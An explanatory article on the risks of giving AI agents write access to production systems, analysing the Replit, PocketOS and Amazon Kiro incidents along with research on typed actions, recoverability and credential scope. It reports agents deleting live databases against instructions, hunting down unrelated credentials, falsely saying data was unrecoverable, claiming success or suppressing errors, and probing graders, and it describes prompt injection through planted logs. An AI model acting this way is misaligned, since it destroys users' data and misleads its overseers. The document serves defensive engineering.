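# Giving autonomous agents write access to production infrastructure: trust boundaries, state and execution gateways

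## How an agent's decision becomes a change to a live system

An autonomous agent is software that chooses its own next actions towards a goal and carries them out through tools. Most current agents are driven by a large language model, which is a system trained to generate text. Companies first used these models to answer questions and suggest code, and now also let agents operate the infrastructure of online services, meaning their servers, databases and network settings. Engineers call the live systems and data that real users depend on *production*, as opposed to staging or test copies. Read access to production lets an agent view these systems and data, while write access lets it create, change and delete them. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, illustrates the difference with a tax agent. If the agent only estimates revenue, a mistake produces a wrong answer, but if it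 files returns and overwrites earlier ones, a mistake has legal and financial consequences.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's production database even though Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything without permission. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), archived in the AI Incident Database, quotes Lemkin's July 19 post saying that the rollback had worked.

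SaaStr puts most of the blame on a design Lemkin had not known about, in which the agent's development work and the live app shared a database. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Such an instruction becomes part of the model's input and makes forbidden commands less likely, but if the model generates one anyway, it runs. A limit enforced outside the model makes the command fail. Replit has since added such a limit. According to its current documentation, the agent works on a separate development database, cannot modify the production database, and sees production data only through a read-only copy.

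*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the case offline as a code repository under a declared freeze, with a bug to fix. The test suite's setup step recreates a table in the production database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 rows. The control version differs only in that its tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Both versions included the freeze instruction, so the difference came from separating the databases.

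The rebuild simplifies the incident somewhat, since SaaStr describes an agent that issued destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Instructions still have some value. When Wang and colleagues gave the same task to two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission and neither deleted any rows. But three sessions per agent are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in two, which few operators would accept for a live database.

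An enforced limit covers only the actions somebody thought to restrict. Replit's agent can still remove a column from the development database, and publishing the app applies that change to production. The safeguard there is the user, who must approve any changes that the publishing screen flags because they could remove data.

### From a log line to a deleted disk

Suppose an online shop slows down at night because a disk has filled up, and an operations agent has the job of fixing it.

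The agent starts from telemetry, which is the logs, measurements and alerts that running systems emit. A program around the model, often called the harness, fetches some of this telemetry and adds it to the model's input. The model's only evidence about the system is this input, which might list volume 7 as 97% full and volume 12 as unattached (a volume is a virtual disk).

From this evidence, the model generates a plan to delete volume 12, which nothing seems to use, and give the space to volume 7. The plan is only text, so even a bad one has not yet changed the system. The model then outputs a tool call, a short structured output that names a tool and its arguments, here a deletion tool and the identifier of volume 12. The harness parses the call and runs the matching code.

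That code sends a request to the control plane, the interfaces through which people and programs create, change and delete infrastructure. The request includes a credential, a secret such as an access token that identifies the sender. The control plane authenticates the request by checking that the credential is genuine, then authorises it by checking whether the holder may perform this operation on this resource. If both checks pass, the control plane deletes the volume, often within seconds. The response returns to the model as more text, and the cycle starts again. The Replit agent's commands went to the database itself rather than to a cloud provider's control plane, but they followed the same sequence of a tool call, a valid credential and a permitted operation.

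A trust boundary is a point where the receiver checks requests because it does not assume that the sender is correct or honest. The control plane's permission check is one, and in a simple set-up it is the only one. Telemetry also comes from outside the model, but often nothing checks it as it enters the model's input.

The damage from the deletion depends on its blast radius, which is everything that one wrong action can damage, directly or through dependencies. Volume 12 may have been unattached only because its server was restarting. If so, the shop loses everything on the volume, including any backups stored there. According to the AI Incident Database, the car-rental software company PocketOS lost both a volume's data and the backups stored on it in April 2026.

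### How an agent differs from a script

A deployment script is a sequence of commands that engineers write in advance to release or update software. Companies have trusted such scripts with production systems for decades. A script can hold the same credential as an agent, so the difference in risk must come from what uses the credential.

A successful test run is much weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in production than of how a script will. Reviewers can read a script before it runs, try it on a test copy and expect the same commands in production. An agent's next command does not exist until the model has processed the result of the last one, and the outcome can vary even from an identical starting point. Wang and colleagues repeated 15 of their rebuilt incidents 30 times each with a single model, and the outcome changed between repetitions in 6 of the 15.

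An agent also reads text that outsiders can write. A model receives the sentences in a log file through the same channel as its instructions, whereas a script that copies the file does nothing with them. *LogJack* (2026), a study of agents that debug cloud systems, points out that applications typically record the user input that triggered an error, so anybody who can type into a web form may be able to get text to the agent. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads, such as a log or a support ticket, to redirect the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack of this sort on agents that run infrastructure, in which crafted requests left misleading telemetry that led the agents to compromise their own clusters. Filtering the telemetry blocked the attack without hurting normal performance.

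When a command fails, a careful script stops, but an agent treats the failure as new information and looks for another way, which is a large part of its usefulness. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 entries in the public issue trackers of coding tools, all from ordinary use. Agents that could not complete a task often altered the environment, suppressed the error or claimed success when they should have stopped. It is unclear how much serious damage this causes. Wang and colleagues attribute only 2 of 199 incidents to a recovery attempt that escalated into the harm, but they label each incident by the cause nearest to the agent's decision, which probably hides some such cases.

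Finally, agents act quickly. DAPLab argues that databases, file systems and similar tools assume users who act slowly and with judgement, and that one action by an agent can spread through several systems before anyone detects it. Requiring manual approval for every step would slow the agent down, but people tire of approving each one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching, but an interruption would come too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

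### Three causes, one command

Suppose the agent deletes volume 12, which turns out to hold the shop's orders. The model may have taken "unattached" to mean "unused". It may have chosen the right volume, but a bug in the tool's code put in the wrong identifier. Such bugs can also cause damage without an agent. Amazon blamed one of its outages on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Or an attacker may have planted a log line that recommended the deletion. In each case the control plane receives a valid credential, the operation "delete" and a volume identifier. An ordinary request has no field for the reason, and the agent would fill in such a field itself if there were one.

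A harmless request can look the same as a destructive one. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approval of individual commands because the prompts interrupted their work. Two of their agents issued DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table, against production systems. Nobody lost anything, because both tables were scratch copies that the developers had just made and intended to rebuild. The same command with a different table name could have destroyed customer records.

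People may still disagree about the cause of an incident after it is over. In December 2025, Amazon's Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers their spending, went down in one region. Anonymous employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was at fault, and press reports described a 13-hour outage that began when Kiro chose to delete and recreate a production environment. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The AI Incident Database records both accounts. They overlap, because in Amazon's account too, somebody or something had a permission it should not have had.

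A filter that looks for injected instructions cannot catch an honest misreading, and honest misreadings seem to be behind much of the reported harm. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, 76 were prompt injection. Injection may still be a serious risk in practice, since skilled attacks may well leave fewer public traces than mistakes that anger customers. A check on the request itself works against all of these causes, provided it can recognise a harmful request without knowing why the agent sent it.

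### How often agents cause damage

Nobody knows how often such incidents happen; there are only collections of reported cases. The AI Incident Database links each event to its press coverage (the Replit deletion is Incident 1152), but it covers all kinds of AI harm and does not consistently record what access an agent had.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the security company Cyera, draws on that database and on other trackers, the security press and community threads. The researchers started with 7,246 records dated September 2023 to May 2026, used a language model to clean and sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused direct harm without any outside attacker. The largest category of damage was deleted data and destroyed code, with 65 cases.

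These figures call for some caution because the damage categories include robotaxis that froze in traffic, a very different kind of harm from a deleted database. The published category totals add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the report does not explain the gap. Cyera also sells products that address this risk, and its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series written around the launch of its Agent Guardian. The 188 cases can still be real, but the company benefits from a broad definition. It also believes that many cases never become public, which is plausible despite its commercial interest.

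The larger problem is that the catalogues count harmful actions but not all actions, so they can't give a rate of harm. If the 188 cases were complete and agents had taken ten million actions in those years, about one action in 53,000 did such damage. With a billion actions, it would be one in 5.3 million. Growth in the count is also hard to interpret without the total. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. If use grew fast enough, cases would rise like this even while each agent was becoming safer.

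*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) states that its 487 records cannot yield a failure rate, and cites NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which attaches the same warning to its own reports. Even proportions within a catalogue are unreliable. Real harm occurred in 24% of the registry's records of actions by generative AI agents, but excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raised that figure to 40%.

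Anthropic's study gives a rough idea of the denominator. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of all sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. A model classified the calls, which all came from one provider's traffic, and the study did not record whether any harm followed.

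In experiments, Wang and colleagues measured how often agents cause harm when a known hazard lies in their path. Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Estimating the rate for deployed agents would also require knowing how often production tasks run into such hazards, which no one has measured.

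### What governs the damage

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that thin evidence on prevalence does not settle how urgent an exposed production boundary is. This seems right, since an operator can learn a lot by inspecting that boundary directly, even without knowing the industry average.

The first thing to establish is what the agent can access. Replit's agent could delete live records because it was working directly on the live database, and a better model would have had the same access.

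The agent also needs an accurate picture of the system. If it reasons well from an outdated list of volumes, it can still delete the wrong one. The most common cause in Wang and colleagues' set of 72 harmful incidents was a wrong target: in 23 cases, the agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount.

In another 21 of the 72 incidents, the agent did roughly what its user had asked but took a high-impact step that would have required a confirmation or a limit in a human process. Often the only safeguard between an agent's decision and the live system is the control plane's permission check, which the agent's credential is designed to pass. An operator can add a person who approves each change, a program that evaluates it, or an execution gateway, which is a component that every permitted change must pass through to reach the target.

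## Choosing which operations the agent may perform

A large cloud provider's control plane accepts thousands of operations, but an agent that clears full disks needs only a few of them. An operator can prevent many accidents by deciding in advance which operations the agent can request. To do this, the operator has to list the effects the agent could cause, work out how to recover from each one, and build an interface that offers only the chosen operations.

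### Listing the possible effects

One command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its target, so a list of commands is a poor starting point. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use to find hazards in aviation and other high-risk fields. The analyst starts by listing everyone with a stake in the system and what each of them values, then turns each value into a possible loss. For each loss, the analyst works out which behaviours could lead to it and writes a rule that a program can enforce on tool calls.

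In the full-disk example, the shop's customers value receiving what they ordered, so one possible loss is a missing order. Deleting the volume that holds the orders would cause that loss, and so would shortening how long the system keeps backups if a disk later failed. A search of the command list for "delete" would miss the backup setting. To prevent the loss, one rule might allow the agent to delete a volume only if a recent copy of it exists, and another might stop the agent from changing backup settings.

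Sequences of calls need the same attention as individual calls. In an example from Doshi et al., a calendar agent reads about a private medical appointment and then mentions it in an email to the user's colleagues, although reading a calendar and sending an email are both ordinary operations. They checked their rules only on a formal model of this small agent, so it is unclear how much work the method would take for a cloud platform with hundreds of services.

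Operations that look like reads also belong on the list. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent program and model on repairing broken infrastructure. One task involved a damaged database whose most recent changes were still in a separate log file. Opening the database to inspect it could cause the database software to discard that log and the evidence needed for the repair. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once.

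### Sorting effects by how to recover from them

Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, sorts operations by what a program can do if one fails or if the whole plan has to stop:

- A *restartable* action can safely run again. If the restart of a crashed service fails halfway, the program simply restarts it again.
- A *reversible* action has an inverse that a program can apply mechanically. After adding three copies of a web server, it can remove three copies.
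- A *compensatable* action needs a recovery step that the plan must spell out. Draining a service means steering traffic away from it, so a plan that drains a service must also include the step that brings the traffic back.
- An *irreversible* action has no way back. Dropping a database table that has no backup is one.

These classes do not form a single scale. For example, a service restart cannot be undone, and calling it "restartable" means only that it is safe to repeat.

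"Reversible" is also a stricter term than it sounds. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if a second action exists that would leave everything as it was before the first. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. If an agent opens a database to the public internet and closes it an hour later, the setting is back to normal, but a stranger may have copied the data. This may be one reason why *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) places changes to permissions in the eleventh of its twelve classes of action, above the release of a wire transfer. Its classes grade consequences as well as reversibility, which may explain why it puts deployment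 to production in the same class even though engineers often roll deployments back.

Some tools come with labels that help a little. Microsoft labels each tool for managing its Azure SRE Agent, which operates systems on Microsoft's cloud, by whether it is destructive, read-only and idempotent (running it several times has the same effect as running it once). None of the labels explains how to undo an operation. Waghmare and Sufi compared labels of this kind with their own classification of 481 tools and found that the two disagreed on 118. If an operator required approval for every change that the agent could not restore exactly, 20 tools would need approval under the classification but not under the labels, and 41 would need it under the labels but not under the classification.

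Waghmare and Sufi's classification is a draft. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of its entries with an AI assistant, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to recover from than classified. Such disagreements are hard to avoid because the right class depends on each site's backups and permissions as well as on the tool. Waghmare and Sufi treat any unrecognised call as irreversible, which causes some needless approvals but is safer than assuming the call can be undone.

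### Harm before the reversal

A reversible action can do harm before it is reversed. If an agent removes four of the five payment servers during a sale, it can add them back within minutes, but customers who could not pay in those minutes may have bought elsewhere.

Many large applications consist of microservices, small services that call one another over a network, so restarting one can disrupt others. The requests it was handling fail or stall, the services that sent them try again, and the extra load can bring down services that were working. Using records of requests from Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that one restart affected a median of 8 services, with a 99th percentile of 59 and a maximum of 177. An agent that has restarted hundreds of services without trouble may therefore have learned little about what happens when it restarts the wrong service.

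Undoing an operation can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent's tool created a database table, another user added a row to it, and the undo step then deleted the table. The database looked as it had before the agent acted, but the other user's row was gone. An operation that is reversible in a test system with no other users may not be in production, where other people are working.

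### Rare deletions and frequent restarts

How much these differences matter depends on how often the agent performs each operation and what a mistake costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 200 writes a day. Of these, 198 restart a service and 2 delete a volume, and 1 in 1,000 writes of either kind is wrong. A wrong restart costs $50 and a wrong deletion costs $500,000. Multiplying the number of writes by the error rate and the cost gives the expected daily loss:

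- Restarts: 198 × 0.001 × $50 = $9.90
- Deletions: 2 × 0.001 × $500,000 = $1,000

Deletions make up 1% of the writes and 99% of the expected loss. The operator is unlikely to notice this from experience, because a wrong restart happens about every five days and a wrong deletion only about every 500 days. The chance of a full year without a wrong deletion is about 48%.

Making deletions recoverable is probably easier than improving the agent enough. Its error rate on deletions would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before the expected loss from them was as low as that from the restarts. If the platform kept deleted volumes for a week, a wrong deletion would cost $5,000 in lost time instead of $500,000 in lost data, and the expected loss from deletions would fall to $10 a day.

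The 1% share in the example is close to the share in Anthropic's sample, where 0.8% of calls were irreversible. However, that sample included reads, and its example of an irreversible call is an email to a customer, which usually does far less damage than losing a storage volume.

An operator could also refuse all irreversible operations, but this blocks useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that looks for a way to undo or compensate for each write before it runs, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. A call with an exact inverse scores *w*, a human expert's confidence in that inverse, up to 1. A call that allows only compensation scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* represents what the compensation cannot recover, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible call scores 0. A sequence of calls gets the score of its weakest step, and the program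 blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if *w* is 1 and *l* is 0.25, the call scores 0.75 and the program blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tried this on simulated customer-service tasks with six models. On airline tasks, four of the six improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But across airline, retail and telecom tasks, only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain improved, and one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail. These scores measure completed tasks, so they capture the work lost to refusals better than the harm prevented. In the example above, the agent requests only two deletions a day, so a person could easily review both.

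### Shell, command list or typed action

A raw shell, or a credential for the full cloud API, lets the agent do anything the credential's permissions allow. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, 2020), a chapter of a book by Google engineers, describes an automated job that only has to write a configuration file and restart a web server. If the job logs in through an ordinary remote shell, it can also stop the server for good, run another program in its place or read any data the server can read. A bug in the job can do all of this on every server at once.

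Recent models often manage well with this much power. The agents in Gao and colleagues' benchmark had full administrator rights, and a review of 16,511 recorded commands flagged 27. Of those, 22 were attempts to inspect the benchmark's grading system, and 2 switched off a security mechanism more broadly than the task required. The other 3 were destructive file operations, including the deletion of live data from one copy of a replicated database. Gao and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a rate of risk, because some logs were missing and the review kept no full record of the commands it cleared. Even a low rate would matter for an agent that issues thousands of commands a week.

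A restricted command set lets the agent run only listed commands. This prevents whole categories of accident, but it also rules out every task that needs an unlisted command. It works best when each entry is very narrow. Barrett and colleagues suggest tying the job's login key to one short script that accepts a configuration file, checks it and restarts the server, so that the key can't be used for anything else. They add that this becomes hard to manage with many different actions. Broader entries are easier to manage but allow more unintended actions. For example, an operator might allow the delete command of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services across many machines, so that the agent can remove a stuck copy of a service. The agent could then also delete an entire group of services by running the same command with a different argument.

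A typed action replaces the command with a kind of form, which has fields for the target and a few parameters, and a declared way to reverse the action. To add capacity, the agent might fill in "Scale", "checkout service" and "+3", and the action's definition gives "−3" as the inverse. Ordinary code outside the agent turns the form into a real command. If no form exists for deleting a volume, the agent cannot request it, whatever it has concluded from the logs. The drawback is that the agent also can't do anything useful that the designers did not foresee.

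*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti et al., 2026) compared these interfaces on a simulated network of about 25 devices, using the same model and budget. In one task, the agent had to change the connections of a customer with 25 sites. With a raw shell, it reached the 40-step limit and failed in all six runs, usually after making about 85% of the connections. With a typed interface, it succeeded in all six runs, taking 3 steps each time. On an easier task, the agent succeeded in 4 of 20 runs with a raw shell and 7 of 20 with a restricted command set, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

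This evidence is more about reliability than safety. No run damaged another customer's service through any of the interfaces, which Bracciale and colleagues credit to the network's strict separation of customers. The typed interface also had a built-in advantage because its designers had already written the code for the hard part of the task.

Microsoft's Azure team had the opposite experience, according to one of its members, sanchitmehta (2025), in *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent*. The developers first built a separate guarded tool for each action because they did not trust the model in production. Within two weeks they had more than 100 tools, and the agent still failed on cases the tools did not cover. They then gave it two broad tools, which run any Azure or Kubernetes command, and found it more reliable. When one of the team's own deployments failed, the agent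 traced the failure to a usage quota and filed a support request for a higher one, although nobody had built a tool for that. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent's built-in tools still include both kinds of command, within the permissions of the agent's own account. The blog post gives no figures on harm.

The two results are compatible. Typed actions help when the designers know the task in advance, but Azure offers hundreds of services that can fail in ways nobody has listed. Much of the quota investigation was reading logs and limits, so an operator could keep much of the agent's flexibility by giving it broad read access and restricting its writes to typed actions. Reads would still need some restriction because they can expose secrets or have side effects.

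For the remaining cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend a *breakglass* mechanism, an emergency way around the normal limits. Few people may use it, and others review its use afterwards. If people use it repeatedly for the same task, the normal interface probably needs a new action.

### Typed actions for microservice recovery

Bindschaedler built and tested a complete system on these principles. Three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4, diagnose a fault, plan a repair and review the plan. The plan can contain only seven actions:

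| Action | Effect | Class | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Restarts a service | Restartable | Run it again |
| Drain | Steers traffic away from a service | Compensatable | RestoreTraffic |
| RestoreTraffic | Brings the traffic back | Reversible | Drain |
| CircuitBreak | Cuts off a failing dependency | Reversible | Reset to default |
| RateLimit | Caps the number of requests | Reversible | Remove the limit |
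| Scale | Adds or removes copies of a service | Reversible | Make the opposite change |
| RollbackConfig | Returns to an earlier configuration | Compensatable | Restore the replaced configuration |

Only a small trusted executor, which Bindschaedler calls a microkernel, can change the running system. It rejects a plan if the agents lack permission for an action, if the target lies outside the services relevant to the incident, or if another plan is using the same resource. It also limits the rate of changes and blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them separately. When it rejects a plan, it identifies the broken rule, and the planning agent gets up to three attempts to repair the plan.

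The executor therefore needs to know which services are relevant. A fixed list would soon be wrong, because the calls between services change with new releases and experiments. A conventional algorithm works out the list from traces, which record the path of each request through the system. It builds a graph of which service called which, starts at the failing service and follows the calls downstream. Services that depend on each other in a loop have to restart together. The full restart group is the failing service, any services in a loop with it, and everything downstream, up to a cap of 30. The services furthest downstream restart first, so they are working again when their callers retry. Any service with more than 20 callers must be drained before it restarts.

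On the Alibaba data, the median group contained one service, but a restart affects a median of eight. A group contains the services that the failing service depends on, while restarting a service harms the services that depend on it. On a test application with known dependencies, the algorithm included no wrong services but missed 6% of the right ones. It misses more when traces are incomplete, and with half of the traces missing, only 46% of the connections were visible. The executor cannot detect that a group is too small.

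Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for more than 30 seconds, not counting the first five seconds. The baseline was each measure's average in the minute before the agent's first action. In a simulation of 100 incidents for each set-up, agents with raw tools caused harm in 77% of incidents, agents limited to typed actions in 24%, and agents with typed actions and a reviewing agent in 4%. Typed actions account for most of the improvement, but the rest depends on the reviewing agent, which is another fallible model.

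For the online tests, Bindschaedler deliberately introduced faults into two small applications. On the main one, which had ten services, raw tools led to harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Typed actions led to no harm in 30 incidents, or in 50 more with the reviewing agent. Seeing no harm in 30 incidents is still consistent with a true rate of up to 12%. A further 100 incidents, spread over five types of fault, also passed without harm. Bindschaedler attributes the higher rates in the simulation to its worst-case assumptions, but this applies only to the typed set-ups, since raw tools did more harm online than in the simulation. The simulated percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

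GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably do less damage with raw tools, so the gap may be smaller now. But the definition of harm excludes lost data. An agent with raw tools could have deleted files that no request needed during the test, and those deletions would not have counted toward its 90%.

Bindschaedler assumes that the agents make mistakes but that nobody is trying to deceive them, and explicitly excludes prompt injection and falsified telemetry. An attacker who can plant log lines might still cause the agents to restart a healthy service, because restarts are permitted.

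The system was also sometimes slower than Kubernetes, which restarts failed services automatically. For services that don't receive traffic from outside, recovery took about 23 seconds, compared with 10 for Kubernetes, because the agents needed 13 seconds to produce their plan. For services that do receive outside traffic, it took about 73 seconds, compared with 75 for Kubernetes.

None of the seven actions can enlarge or delete a volume, so the agent at the online shop could not have deleted volume 12 through this interface, but it also could not have made room on the full disk. An organisation can add an action for making room by declaring the action's class, its means of recovery and the resources it locks. These limits hold only if the agent has no other route to the control plane. If it can read a file that contains a cloud access token, it can send the delete request directly.

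## Limiting what each credential can reach

If an agent finds an access token, the damage it can do depends on what the token permits. After authenticating a request, the control plane authorises it only if it falls within the credential's *scope*, the set of operations and resources the credential covers. Under the principle of *least privilege*, an operator gives each credential only the scope its task needs.

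### Choices in issuing a credential

Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers three kinds of API token. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token permits anything its owner can do in every workspace (a team's shared area) the owner belongs to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers a single environment, such as staging or production, within one project.

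None of these separates reading from writing. Railway does that through OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program limited access without handing over a password. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* explains that the program requests viewer, member or admin access, and the user picks the workspaces or projects it applies to. Even read access can be dangerous, because a program that can read a database password can use it to log in and write. Railway prevents this for people with its viewer role by hiding environment variables, the settings where applications often keep their passwords.

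Credentials also differ in how long they work. A Railway API token works until somebody deletes it, while an OAuth access token expires after one hour, according to Railway.

The operator must also decide whose identity the agent uses. Borrowing an engineer's identity is convenient, but it gives the agent every permission the engineer has collected for other jobs, and the logs may not show which of the two acted. A separate identity takes more work to set up. There is little official guidance so far. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

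### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental companies, kept its database on Railway. An AI agent deleted the company's production data on April 24, 2026, and its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Crane was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It needed a token for Railway's API, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. The agent sent a single request with the token, the operation volumeDelete and a volume identifier.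 The token was valid and permitted volume deletion, so Railway's API deleted the volume holding the production database. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is also generated text, and may not describe what led to the request. The project's configuration already included written safety rules, but they didn't prevent the deletion, just as Lemkin's instructions in capital letters had no effect.

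Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway, but he also accepted some. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

### Which token would have stopped it

Crane complained that every Railway token effectively gave unrestricted "root" access and that nothing had warned him. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's was an account token, the widest kind. He conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. In Railway's current documentation, users get an account token by selecting "No workspace" from a menu, which someone in a hurry could easily mistake for the most limited option.

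If the agent had found a different token, Railway's documented rules suggest these outcomes:

| Token in the file | What it covers | Deleting the production volume |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can access | Allowed, as happened |
| Workspace token | Everything in PocketOS's workspace | Allowed |
| Project token for production | The production environment | Allowed |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment | Refused |
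| OAuth token with viewer access | Reading in the chosen projects | Refused |

The table is based on the assumption that the volume belonged only to production. The agent wrote that it had not checked whether staging and production shared a volume. With a shared volume, a staging token would have protected production only if Railway confined the deletion to staging.

A staging token would have suited the agent's task, but Crane had made this one for managing domains. If those domains belonged to production, the narrowest API token for the job was a project token for production. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, Railway user 0xsikipon reports that project tokens can delete volumes. So even a careful choice among the three token types could have left a token on Crane's computer that could destroy the database. Crane was right that Railway could not limit tokens to one kind of operation,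 though it could limit them by environment, which Crane had denied.

OAuth comes closer to that. In the support thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 asked why a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee answered that it must be an OAuth token, which needs admin access for deletions, and that personal API tokens skip this check. The thread is about services, but a member-level OAuth token might well have failed to delete a volume too.

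Restricting people's access would probably not have helped. Railway's *Environment RBAC* lets customers on certain plans restrict production to administrators, but an account token has its owner's permissions, and the founder of a small company is normally an administrator.

### The backups that reappeared

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane posted that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted them. PocketOS restored that backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars.

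Railway recovered the data, however. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups. Railway did not say in its statements which of these copies it used.

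The two accounts are consistent if the three-month-old backup was the newest one Crane could reach himself. In that case, PocketOS lost a weekend, not three months of reservations. On Saturday morning, Railway had told Crane only that it was investigating, so neither he nor PocketOS's customers could have known this. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, matching the delay already in place for deletions from its dashboard.

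### The Cost Explorer dispute

In the Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025, the agent started the job with an engineer's permissions, so it did not have to search for a credential.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times based its account of Kiro's 13-hour outage on four people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) treated AI coding tools like Kiro as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers did not need that approval here.

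In its rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions a person or program can take on). It said the interruption affected only one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

Amazon did not deny that an engineer had been using Kiro, but called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. In its rebuttal, it did not mention the decision to delete and recreate the environment. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration to compare with the 13 hours. The Financial Times also attributed a second outage to AWS. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

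The argument over "user error" mixes up whether the role allowed the deletion with whether a person who had that role would have chosen it. The role did allow it, and would have allowed a person or a script to do the same. Amazon's point that any developer tool could have caused the interruption doesn't answer the second question. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this is hard for outsiders to assess because, as The Stack points out, AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year. If Kiro does ask for approval by default, somebody either approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which makes the second more likely.

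Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. The wording also leaves open whether a peer reviews each change or only the granting of access. Reviewing only the granting of access would have caught an overly broad role, but not a bad decision by someone who was supposed to have that role.

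Amazon told Fortune (2026) that AWS was not involved in the separate outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, and denied reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon acknowledged that one of those incidents involved AI, but blamed systems that let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

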